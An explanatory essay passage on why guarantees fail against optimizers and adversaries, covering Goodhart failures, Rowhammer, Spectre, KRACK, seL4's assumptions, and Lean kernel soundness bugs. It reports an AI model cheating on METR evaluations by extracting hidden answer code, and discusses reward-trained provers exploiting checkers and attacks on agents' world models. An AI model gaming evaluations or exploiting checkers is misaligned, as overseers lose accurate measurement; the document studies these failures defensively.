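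Engineers normally give such a chip a clock, so that signals have time to settle between ticks and every cell outputs a clean 0 or 1. Thompson left the clock out. The evolved circuit separated the tones almost perfectly using about a third of the cells. Some of those cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They presumably acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, which a circuit diagram leaves out. The circuit also did worse in another corner of the same chip, and it worked reliably only within the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved.

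In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. They used an evolutionary algorithm to set roughly 1,500 switches connecting ten transistors. Some of the successful circuits were actually radio receivers. They used tracks on the circuit board as aerials and amplified signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed steady long enough to earn a good score.

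The search in these experiments tested every candidate on real hardware, so nothing misled it. The engineers were mistaken in picturing a circuit as a set of components joined only by wires. The greenhouse agent's crates are a similar case, since they really do cut the heating bill. A more accurate world model would have fixed the controller whose model wrongly predicted that it could make fireballs vanish, but it would help the greenhouse agent find more solutions like the crates.

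People often want a search to find surprising solutions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 of them from across machine learning. One is the Go program AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which broke the conventions of the game and helped AlphaGo win. Others exploit loopholes in their tasks. The collection includes only surprising cases, so it can't show how often a search produces something harmful.

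The loopholes have already made some AI systems hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

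If METR counts cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes as nearly seven working weeks. If it excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, and other evidence led it to believe the model was not far beyond the state of the art. The rule that a higher score means more ability is also a hedged law, and it failed here because the model could reach parts of the environment the testers had assumed it would leave alone.

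### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

- In *regressional* failure, selecting for a high score also selects for the error in the score. This is the optimizer's curse.
- In *extremal* failure, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes where optimization ends up.
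- In *causal* failure, the measure and the goal usually go together, but the agent changes the measure by a route that doesn't affect the goal.
- In *adversarial* failure, another agent with its own goal takes advantage of the fact that someone is optimizing the measure.

The first three kinds of failure can happen without an opponent. Extremal failure can be much worse than the optimizer's curse, because the error can be far larger than the model's typical error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a straight line predicts the benefit of a treatment from its dose. The line fits past data well because it is badly wrong only over a narrow range near the maximum dose. An optimizer picks the maximum, where the real benefit is zero. As the range gets narrower, the average error on past data approaches zero, but still none of the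 benefit predicted at the maximum dose is real.

Thompson's circuit probably fits here too. An engineer's circuit that works on one chip will usually work on the next, but the search went outside the set of designs for which that is true. GPT-5.6 Sol's extraction of the answer is closer to causal failure, because it raised the score without the model solving the task. Holding ice against the greenhouse's thermometer would be another example of causal failure.

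### Penalizing plans where the model is uncertain

The standard remedy is to make the agent pessimistic about plans that the model knows little about. The designers estimate how wrong the model could be about each plan, call this u(plan), and have the agent maximize

predicted value − u(plan)

Suppose u really does bound the error, so that prediction and truth never differ by more than u. Let a be the plan that the agent chooses and b any other plan. Then

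true(a) ≥ predicted(a) − u(a) ≥ predicted(b) − u(b) ≥ true(b) − 2u(b)

The first and last steps use the bound on the error, and the middle step holds because a has the best penalized score. The chosen plan is therefore always at least as good as its penalized score. It is also almost as good as the best of the familiar plans, for which u is small.

A fixed margin doesn't give such a bound when errors are normally distributed. Suppose the greenhouse model must predict a peak below 37 °C before the agent may act. A plan whose true peak is 41 °C then passes only if the model underestimates the peak by more than four standard deviations. Among 100 such plans, the chance that any passes is about 0.3%. Among a million, about 32 will pass, so the margin has to grow with the number of plans searched.

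In practice u has to come from somewhere, and a common source is disagreement. The designers train several models and penalize plans on which their predictions diverge. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists MOPO, a well-known method of penalizing uncertainty, among the defences against errors in learned models. (Attackers can also cause such errors on purpose.)

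The evidence for the penalty is mixed. Lu and colleagues scored plans with three separately trained copies of a world model. Averaging the three scores beat a single copy in 16 of 18 test configurations. Adding a penalty for disagreement reduced the number of wins to 12, and doubling the penalty reduced it to 11. But on PushT, when the planner could act, observe and replan, the penalty raised the success rate from 90.8% to 92.0%.

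Copies of a model can also agree and all be wrong. Lu and colleagues trained copies from the same starting model by the same method, varying only the random choices made during training, and found that at most 28% of the copies' error was independent. Training each copy by a different method increased the independent part in all six combinations of model and task they tried. But copies trained on the same data still tend to have the same gaps where the data are missing something. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) similarly notes that the most important events, such as rare faults, may never appear in the training data.

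Suppose the greenhouse owner trains three models on a gardener's records, in which the vents were always clear, so none of the models has learned that blocked vents matter. For a warm evening with crates against the vents and the heater at full power, all three predict 40 °C. Because they agree, the penalty is zero, but the air will reach 55 °C. A search can even lead to such cases, because it now favours plans whose estimated uncertainty is too low, as well as plans whose predicted results are too good.

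This failure is avoidable if u measures how far a plan departs from anything in the records, whether or not the models agree about it. Crates would then count as unfamiliar if the records describe the vents closely enough to show the difference. The agent has to stay close to what people have already done, but this restriction can be worthwhile where the model is poor. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues averaged the 30 most relevant human-made or scripted demonstrations and carried out the result without using the model. This solved 127 tasks, while letting the model choose among the same demonstrations solved at most 87. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the better plans in a trusted range, follow a similar idea.

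A penalty for uncertainty protects only temporarily against effects the designers left out. It may discourage the agent from trying crates for the first time. But if the agent moves some crates for another reason and the heating bill falls, its model of the vents improves. The next plan to use crates carries a smaller penalty, because the agent now has good evidence that they save money.

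## How can an attack succeed against a system that has been proved correct?

Thompson's evolved circuit worked partly through effects that its circuit diagram left out. Attackers look for such effects on purpose, and they have found some that can defeat a program even when its correctness proof is valid.

Suppose a program keeps a flag in memory, 0 for an ordinary user and 1 for an administrator, and an ordinary user wants to change it to 1. We can prove that this can't happen. The flag starts at 0, a memory cell changes only when an instruction writes to it, and no instruction available to the user writes to this one, so the flag stays 0. The proof covers every program the user could run, much as the greenhouse proof covered every sequence of heater settings. But it describes an abstract machine, in which memory keeps whatever a program last wrote to it and an instruction has only the effects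 listed in the processor's manual. The real machine stores the flag as electric charge, which leaks out of the memory cell.

### Reading memory can change it

Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as charge in a capacitor, and the capacitors sit in rows. Because the charge leaks away, the computer refreshes each row about every 64 milliseconds. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported that reading one row repeatedly makes the neighbouring rows lose charge faster, so some of their bits flip before the next refresh. Of the 129 memory modules they tested, 110 had such errors, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. In the most sensitive module, 139,000 reads were enough to cause an error.

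Security researchers call this effect Rowhammer. It breaks the proof about the flag because the attacker only has to read memory they are already allowed to read. Reading changes nothing in the abstract machine, so nobody had a reason to limit it. In 2015, researchers at Google's Project Zero used such flips to take full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary program.

Kim and colleagues also proposed a defence whose strength one can calculate. Every time the computer reads a row, it refreshes one of the two neighbouring rows with a small probability p, picking the neighbour at random. A particular neighbour then gets a refresh with probability p/2 per read, so

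chance of no refresh during N reads = (1 − p/2)^N

For p = 0.001 and N = 139,000, this is less than one in 10^30. Knowing about the defence doesn't help the attacker, because nobody can predict the refreshes. But the calculation assumes that a bit needs 139,000 reads to flip, and memory makers have since packed the cells closer together. A 2020 study of newer chips found bits that flipped after 9,600 reads, split evenly between the two adjacent rows. With the same p, the chance of no refresh is about 0.8%, and the attacker can try at least fifteen times a second. Restoring the old margin takes more than fourteen times as many extra refreshes.

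Manufacturers mostly chose a different defence, Target Row Refresh, in which the memory chip tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes how attackers got past it on DDR4 memory by using more rows than the chip could track, and notes that similar attacks worked on some newer DDR5 memory. In September 2025, a team from ETH Zurich and Google announced Phoenix, an attack that flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 modules they tested, all from one manufacturer. It took control of an ordinary computer in as little as 109 seconds. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) cites Phoenix and two more attacks from the same 2026 conference, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, which both start from graphics processors (GPUs).

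GPUs hold the weights of most large AI models while they run. *GPUHammer* reported the first Rowhammer flips in GPU memory, and in its demonstration a single flipped bit could ruin an image classifier. NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error correction, which repairs isolated wrong bits. *GPUThor* (2026) then described new access patterns for attacking GPUs that have error correction, by an attacker who needs no special privileges and may simply be renting time on the same GPU as the victim. (Designers of error-correcting codes usually have random errors in mind, and an attacker's errors are not random.)

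### Cancelled work leaves traces

A processor would be slow if it waited for every piece of data from memory, so modern processors predict which instructions come next and run them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor cancels the results, and the registers and memory end up as the manual describes. But the cancelled instructions may have copied data into the cache, a small, fast memory next to the processor, and a program that later reads this data gets it sooner. In January 2018, several teams disclosed that attackers can recover secrets by measuring these timing differences.

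In the Meltdown attack, a program tries to read the operating system's memory. Affected processors briefly compute with the forbidden value before blocking the access, which leaves a trace in the cache. The researchers recovered the operating system's memory at up to about 500 kilobytes per second. In Spectre, the attacker influences the processor's guesses so that the victim's own program briefly takes a path it should never take, such as continuing as if a position outside a list had passed the check that it lies inside. A proof that the program always makes this check before using the position still holds, but it covers only the path whose results the processor keeps, and the secret leaks from a path that the processor cancelled.

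Operating systems now hide most of their memory from ordinary programs, which stops Meltdown but slows the system somewhat, and newer processors have hardware fixes. Spectre has been harder to remove because processors get much of their speed from guessing. Programmers can block the guesses at sensitive places in their code, but they have to know where those places are, and researchers keep finding new variants.

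### A cheap device on the memory bus

Cloud customers who don't trust the owner of a computer can run their programs in an *enclave*, whose memory the processor encrypts. In 2025 three research teams defeated enclaves by fitting a small device between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM, whose device cost about $50, redirected some of the processor's memory accesses. WireTap and TEE.fail, with equipment costing under $1,000, recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text, so an observer could recognize repeated values. The teams used this to extract secret keys.

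Intel's first enclaves had stronger protection because the processor kept a tree of checksums and counters that exposed any altered or outdated data. But the tree slowed memory down and covered only about 128 megabytes. To protect a server's whole memory, Intel gave up the tree and assumed that nobody would tamper with the connection to the memory. After the 2025 attacks, Intel and AMD pointed out that their security claims exclude physical attacks of this kind.

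The exclusion is a shielding condition. It is reasonable for a locked data centre with trustworthy staff, but it defeats much of the enclave's purpose for a customer who bought it as protection against those staff.

Battering RAM also bypasses a fix that AMD introduced after a 2024 attack used memory modules that misreported their size. The fix makes the processor check the modules when the computer starts, but the new device behaves normally during start-up and redirects memory accesses only afterwards.

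### The Wi-Fi key that stayed secret

An abstraction can also leave out details unrelated to hardware. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, the two exchange four messages to agree on a key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that the key stays secret and that each side can verify the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on this exchange.

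Their attacker makes the network repeat one of the messages. The phone responds by installing the same key again, which sets its packet counter back to the start. WPA2 scrambles each message m by combining it bit by bit with a stream k computed from the key and the counter: c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If the counter repeats, two messages share the same stream and it cancels out:

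c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The attacker sees c₁ and c₂ over the air. If they can guess m₁, perhaps because it is a standard greeting, they can compute m₂.

Both proved properties still held during the attack, since the key was secret and the two sides had correctly identified each other. Changhua He and colleagues had modelled how the two sides agree on a key but not when a device installs it, and the standard didn't forbid installing it twice. Vendors changed their software so that a repeated message no longer resets the counter. In 2020, Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger built a larger model that includes key installation and counters, and proved that the repaired protocol resists attacks of this kind.

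### What the seL4 proofs assume

The designers of seL4 have been unusually open about where their proofs stop. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. When Klein (2009) and a dozen colleagues announced the first proof, they assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the management of caches and the hardware were correct, and proved the rest. An automatic tool now checks the compiler's output on some types of processor, so there the compiler is no longer an assumption. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those that remain:

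- The hand-written assembly code is correct. On ARM processors there are about 340 lines of it.
- The hardware works according to its specification, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
- The assembly code manages the caches and address-translation hardware correctly, and these don't affect what the kernel does.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel and leave it in the right initial state.
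- The developers have identified every condition that memory needs in order to behave normally while the kernel runs. The proof checker can't confirm that they haven't missed one.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved.
- The model includes every channel through which information can leak. Only the confidentiality proof needs this, and the developers know it to be false, because the model leaves out timing.

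The seL4 proofs also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof checker checked the proof correctly. The seL4 project considers both assumptions much safer than the ones above. It notes elsewhere that not every property has been proved on every platform.

Most of the attacks described so far correspond to an item on this list. Rowhammer and the devices on the memory bus violate the assumption about hardware, and Spectre uses a timing channel of the kind the model leaves out. KRACK doesn't fit the list, because the problem there was that the proof covered less than the user needed.

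The developers argue that assumptions are not a weakness, because a reviewer can concentrate on a few small, specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. This argument is fair for assembly and boot code, which people can read, but much weaker for the one-line assumption that "the hardware works according to its specification", which covers billions of transistors.

Rowhammer also shows that an assumption about hardware can be an assumption about how programs behave. The seL4 proofs hold for any program a user runs, including a hostile one. But some memory flips bits when a program reads it too often, so the hardware works correctly only if nobody runs such a program. The proofs place no limit on how often a user's program reads memory, even though enough reading can make them inapplicable. Once the greenhouse agent could stack crates against the vents, it too had a permitted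 action that could make its guarantee inapplicable.

### Where the bugs in verified software are

Despite these attacks, studies that searched verified software for ordinary bugs suggest that verification does make software more reliable. The best-known is *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, which Xuejun Yang and colleagues published in 2011. They generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and looked for disagreements in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers they tested was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Its early bugs were in parts without a proof, chiefly the front end that reads the source code. After its main developer extended the proof to some of this code, tests using about six years of processor time found no further wrong translations.

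Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network, 3 in the verification tools and 2 in specifications. They searched for more than eight months and found none in the verified protocols. Over one year, users and developers of four mature but unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system.

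Some of the 16 bugs were serious. The algorithms behind one system, Chapar, assume a reliable network, but its servers sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them. A client could therefore see a reply without the request that had caused it. Chapar's developers answered that the data are consistent as long as communication has the properties they assumed. This defence, which Sober also offered for biological laws, is correct but of little help to someone whose network drops packets.

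In another system, IronFleet, the build tool read only the first message in the verifier's output, so it missed a later one reporting that the prover had crashed. Whenever the prover crashed, any program passed as verified, even one that asserted something false.

Fonseca and colleagues explain why the protocols had no bugs. A verified part can fail its proved property only if the developers make one mistake in the code and another in the specification or the verifier that hides the first. Such pairs are rare when both mistakes are accidental, but they would be more common if whoever writes the code and the proof were searching for anything the verifier will accept.

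Experience with cryptographic software is similar, though less clear-cut. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of HACL*, a library that Firefox and Linux use. It has 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Twice, the developers found mistakes in the specifications they were proving the code against. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code. Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified parts of libcrux, a newer library from the company Cryspen.

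That claim is now in dispute. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four, including a wrong constant and a false proof, were in what Kobeissi calls "formally verified specification and proof code". The paper reached its present form in June, four months after Bhargavan's reply, so Bhargavan wasn't necessarily wrong at the time. The four errors show that the statement and the supporting proof code need checking too, though they are too few to show that proofs don't work.

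### AI systems are searching the boundary

By 2026, AI agents were writing verified software and attacking it. Ten agents wrote lean-zip, a data-compression program, and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. One of their main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. In April, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described how its author removed the proofs and documentation and told a Claude agent to look for faults. The agent ran the program almost 106 million times on altered and malformed input.

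It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that a malformed archive could crash the program through the archive-reading code, which nobody had verified. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run and that every proof about such a program assumes is correct. The theorem about compression didn't cover the malformed archive because it concerns only files that lean-zip has compressed itself, and an attacker would naturally send some other file.

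A few months later, AI systems helped find errors in Lean's *kernel*, the small part that checks whether a proof is valid. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 credit Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a bug that let a malicious program get Lean to accept a proof of "false", from which any theorem follows. The developers judged the bug minor because such a program could already cheat in simpler ways and because the bug did not affect comparator, their recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

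The next bug did get past comparator. A forum post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It exploited a gap in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions, which the developers fixed within an hour of receiving a minimal example. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this gap, but according to Lean's notes of 28 July 2026, Kumar showed that one proof could exploit the kernel's bug together with an unrelated bug in nanoda. Two independent checkers therefore protect less well against someone who looks for a flaw in each than against honest mistakes.

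Lean's notes of 10 August 2026 list three further definite soundness bugs, one of which affected comparator. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a version of Lean released after these bugs were fixed marked a bogus short proof of the theorem as correct.

Accidental errors are unlikely to take the form of such an exploit, so none of this suggests that earlier Lean proofs are generally wrong. The danger is greater when an AI system earns a reward for each proof that the checker accepts, because training then selects for exploits as well as valid proofs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) tries to prevent this by trusting no agent and no automated solver. Its agents built verified checkers for the solvers' answers, so a solver bug can no longer produce a false "verified" result. For the programs it evaluated, this removed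 the need to trust a large solver, but the approach still requires trust in kernels, compilers, a few parsers and the specifications.

Specifications may become the weakest of these. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) discusses a project in which agents wrote machine-checked proofs for 239 entry points in 123 software libraries and found hundreds of bugs in the process. The agents took each specification from existing test code, which typically calls a library's functions in one particular order. A proof for that order does not cover any other order in which a program might call them, yet the library may still be labelled "verified".

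### Does a better model end the problem?

The usual response to an attack is to add the missing effect to the model, as Cremers and colleagues did for Wi-Fi. For Spectre, Marco Guarnieri and colleagues proposed *hardware-software contracts* in 2021. Such a contract states what an attacker might learn from each instruction the processor runs, including those it runs on a wrong guess and then cancels. For example, it might state that the attacker can learn which addresses the program reads but not the values stored there.

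Let C(p, s) be everything that the contract lets an attacker observe when program p runs with secret s, and H(p, s) everything that an attacker can really measure on the chip. The chip's designers have to ensure that, for all programs and all pairs of secrets,

if C(p, s) = C(p, s′), then H(p, s) = H(p, s′)

Programmers have to ensure that their program p satisfies C(p, s) = C(p, s′) for any two secrets s and s′. Then H(p, s) = H(p, s′), so the measurements are the same for every secret and reveal nothing about it. Programmers no longer need to know how the chip makes its guesses, and its designers can work without knowing which programs will run on it.

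This is progress because it replaces a vague hope about hardware with a statement that people can test. A tool called Revizor (2022) tests commercial processors by running random programs and looking for cases in which the contract predicts equal observations but the measurements differ. It has found both known and new leaks. In 2023, researchers went further and proved that three small processors with open designs each satisfy a contract.

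But H in such a proof is a model of what an attacker can see in each tick of the processor's clock. Many processors slow their clock when they draw too much power, and the power they draw depends on the data they process. Two runs can therefore take the same number of ticks but different amounts of time. In the 2022 Hertzbleed attack, researchers used this difference to extract a secret key over a network from software written to take the same number of ticks for every secret. One could add power and clock speed to the contract, but someone might then find another effect it leaves out.

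seL4's developers accept that this has no final step, and write that "there will always be some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world". That doesn't make refinement pointless. The repaired Wi-Fi protocol has a proof that rules out KRACK, new processors resist Meltdown, and CompCert's verified steps have held up under years of testing. Each of these repairs removed a way in for good, or close to it. In other cases the repair depended on a number or a condition that later changed, like the 139,000 reads or the memory check at start-up.

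The level of detail at which a model stops also affects what access an attacker needs. Anyone who can run a program on a shared computer can attempt Spectre or Rowhammer, while the 2025 attacks on enclaves needed someone to open the machine and fit a device, which is usually much harder for a human criminal. For an AI agent, the difficulty depends on what the agent controls. If the greenhouse agent can run its own programs on the computer that enforces the 3 kW limit, it could affect the charge in that computer's memory, so the greenhouse proof also depends on how many reads it takes to flip a bit. If the agent can only send a number between 0 and 3,000 to a separate controller, it has far fewer ways to affect the controller's memory, and a much simpler model of the controller may be enough.

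## Why do guarantees against random failure not carry over to intelligent adversaries?

Engineers have good methods for machines whose parts fail by chance. They estimate how often each part fails, add a spare where the risk is too high, and multiply the probabilities to find how often everything fails at once. Aircraft are very safe partly because of such calculations. But the calculations are little help in predicting failures like Rowhammer, which happen because somebody looked for a way to cause them.

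*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contrasts "Murphy's computer", the usual kind of machine, where things go wrong by accident, with "Satan's computer", a network under an opponent's control that gives answers which are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

One of their examples is a British bank that stored each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it while the bank's main computers were busy at night. Nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A thief with card-writing equipment replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's, typed his own PIN and took the victim's money. Random damage from a scratch or a stray magnet would almost never turn one valid account number into another while leaving the rest of the strip intact.

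Short programs have this problem too. The security protocols that Anderson and Needham discuss are only about two to five messages long, yet one had a disastrous flaw that nobody noticed for twelve years. In that protocol, Alice signs a temporary key and encrypts the result for Bob, but the signed part doesn't mention Bob. He can therefore remove the outer encryption, re-encrypt the signed key for Charlie, and impersonate Alice until her timestamp expires. Years of random transmission errors would not have revealed this flaw.

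### The multiplication that fails

Suppose the greenhouse overheats only when the vents are blocked, the heater is stuck at full power and the evening is warm. Each condition holds in one hour out of a hundred. If they are independent, all three coincide in one hour out of a million, or about once in 114 years.

Now suppose someone who wants to kill the plants can block the vents. They wait for a warm evening when the heater happens to be stuck, which occurs in one hour out of 10,000, or about once every 14 months. If they can also jam the heater, they only need to wait for a warm evening, which occurs in one hour out of 100.

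For any three events, the exact rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

If failures A and B are independent, an engineer can replace P(B, given A) with P(B), which is small. But an adversary who causes A in order to exploit B waits until B has happened or causes it too, so P(B, given A) is close to 1. The engineer may therefore have measured each failure rate correctly and still underestimate the probability that the failures occur together.

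Spare parts have the same weakness, as when a single proof exploited unrelated bugs in Lean's kernel and in a separate checker.

### A checksum anyone can compute

A checksum is a short number that the sender computes from a message and attaches to it, so that the receiver can repeat the calculation and compare the results. A 32-bit checksum has 2³² possible values, so a randomly garbled message passes about once in 4.3 billion times. If someone alters the message on purpose and replaces the checksum with a newly computed one, the message passes every time.

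WEP, the original encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, tried to prevent this by encrypting the checksum along with the message. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner (2001), in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, showed that the encryption doesn't help. Like WPA2 later, WEP combined the data bit by bit with a stream k that depends on a secret key. If M is the message and c(M) its checksum, the transmitted text is

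C = (M, c(M)) ⊕ k

WEP's checksum is linear, which means that c(M ⊕ D) = c(M) ⊕ c(D) for any change D. The attacker picks the bits to flip, writes them as D, and combines the intercepted text with D and its checksum:

C ⊕ (D, c(D)) = (M ⊕ D, c(M ⊕ D)) ⊕ k

The attacker can thus produce a correctly encrypted message with a correct checksum without needing the key or the original message. Borisov and colleagues used this to change a packet's destination address, so that the Wi-Fi access point would decrypt the packet and forward it to the attacker over the internet. A second checksum inside the packet made this harder, but the attacker could guess the necessary correction several times because the access point silently discarded wrong guesses.

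The remedy is a *message authentication code*, a checksum that depends on a secret key as well as on the message. An attacker without the key has to guess the code. If the code is well designed and 32 bits long, each guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. This is the same chance as for random errors, but it now holds for any change the attacker chooses, because the randomness comes from the key instead of from noise on the line. Refreshing memory rows at random to defend against Rowhammer relies on the same idea.

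A probabilistic guarantee can hold against an intelligent opponent if its randomness comes from something the opponent can neither see nor influence, but it weakens as the opponent makes more attempts. At a million guesses per second, an attacker could try every 32-bit code in little more than an hour, so designers use longer codes.

### Why liars require more machines than crashes do

Several computers that have to agree on a decision, such as whether the heater may run tonight, can tolerate the failure of some of them. Let n be the number of computers and f the number that may fail. Since f of them could be down, the system can't wait for more than n − f answers. Any two groups of n − f computers have at least

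(n − f) + (n − f) − n = n − 2f

members in common, and the shared members keep the groups from reaching different decisions. If computers fail only by crashing, one shared member is enough, because it gives both groups the same answer. So n − 2f must be at least 1, and n at least 2f + 1.

A computer that an attacker has taken over can tell one group "yes" and the other "no". In the worst case, all f such computers are among the shared members, so there must be at least f + 1 shared members for one of them to be honest. This gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. Three computers can handle one crash, but it takes four to handle one liar. (Fewer can suffice if messages are signed and always arrive within a known time.)

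Even with a fourth computer, the designers still have to choose f, the number of faulty computers the protocol can tolerate. If each of the four fails independently on 1% of days, two or more fail on the same day only 0.06% of the time, so f = 1 seems generous for random failures. But if all four run the same software, an intruder who knows how to take over one can take over the rest. The protocol protects against anything a captured computer might send, but only if no more than f computers are captured.

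### Random noise mostly points sideways

For a linear image classifier, one can calculate how much an opponent gains by choosing a disturbance instead of leaving it to chance. The classifier multiplies each number in the image by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. An image with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and the threshold defines a flat boundary through that space.

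Let r be the distance from an image to the boundary. An attacker who knows the weights moves the image straight towards the boundary and needs a step of length r. A random direction is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average, and typically only about 1/√d of a random step's length points at the boundary. A random step therefore has to be about √d × r long to cross.

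Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this holds up to constant factors with high probability, though the constants are fairly loose for a single random direction. They extended the result to curved boundaries that don't bend too sharply, and reported that their estimates fit deep neural networks well. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found the same scaling for other kinds of noise.

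A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, whose square root is about 390. If an attacker can fool a classifier by changing each brightness value by a tenth of a level on a scale of 0 to 255, random noise has to change each value by about 39 levels, 390 times as much, to do the same. A classifier can therefore pass a severe test with random noise and still be fooled by an invisible change.

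Partial control is also dangerous. Fawzi and colleagues considered an attacker who can choose any step within a randomly selected m-dimensional part of a d-dimensional space. This attacker needs a step of about √(d/m) × r, where r is the length of the shortest step that would succeed with full control. With control over 1% of the dimensions, the step is only about ten times as long as r.

### Attacking an agent's world model

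Some developers propose that a software agent should check its commands in a learned world model before running them. The model predicts what a real computer would print. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) asked in *False Prophets* how an attacker could make these predictions wrong. In one of their examples, a clean-up script deletes the contents of a folder whose name is stored in a variable. The model assumes the variable is set, as it would be on a common build service, but it is empty on the real machine, so the script deletes system programs.

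The researchers tested two models, Qwen-AgentWorld with 35 billion parameters and Meta's Code World Model (CWM) with 32 billion. A free language model wrote 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven weaknesses. They ran every script in an isolated environment and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real output exactly.

| What the script relies on | Wrong output, Qwen-AgentWorld | Wrong output, CWM |
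|---|---|---|
| Network, devices or clock | 95% | 89% |
| Very long output | 75% | 84% |
| Randomness or the timing of processes | 69% | 91% |
| Details of software versions | 59% | 91% |
| Long computations | 52% | 69% |
| Code that looks like something else | 9% | 69% |
| Instructions hidden in comments | 4% | 45% |

The tricks that usually work on language models, in the last two rows, barely affected Qwen-AgentWorld. It failed mostly where the answer depended on facts it had no way of knowing. For example, both models predicted that a network connection named "eth0" was up, but the test machine had no such connection. Both also underestimated running times in 95% of cases. Qwen-AgentWorld gave the right answer to one script's calculation, which had not finished after an hour on the real machine.

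These figures are rates of wrong predictions, not of completed attacks. Many wrong predictions are harmless, and Imgrund and colleagues knew of no publicly available agent that relied on such a model. They also designed the scripts to be hard, so the rates don't show how often the models err in ordinary use. An attacker has less reason to care about the rates, because both models are public and the attacker can try scripts on their own copy until one works. Even at the 4% error rate in the last row, the model still gets some scripts wrong.

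Average-case tests may miss these weaknesses. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which introduced the first of the two models, an AI judge gives the 35-billion-parameter version 54 out of 100 on terminal tasks. The judge accepts any plausible timestamp, process number or version of preinstalled software, since no simulator could predict the real one. This is sensible for measuring general quality, though it means the score can't be compared with the exact matches in *False Prophets*. But an attacker can write a script that runs its harmful part only for certain timestamps or versions. The judge would then accept a plausible but wrong value, even though that value decides whether the script does damage.

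Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, call the danger a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified. As a partial fix, Imgrund and colleagues suggest that the agent look up the date or draw the random numbers beforehand, give them to the world model, and force the real run to use the same values. This doesn't help when the outcome depends on which of several processes finishes first.

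### When the attacker reads the risk assessment

American agencies have used a formula to decide which sites to protect against terrorism:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Some methods calculate the risk of an attack by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the resulting loss). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that such methods can misdirect the money spent on protection. One reason is that attackers respond to what the defender does, so the three terms depend on one another.

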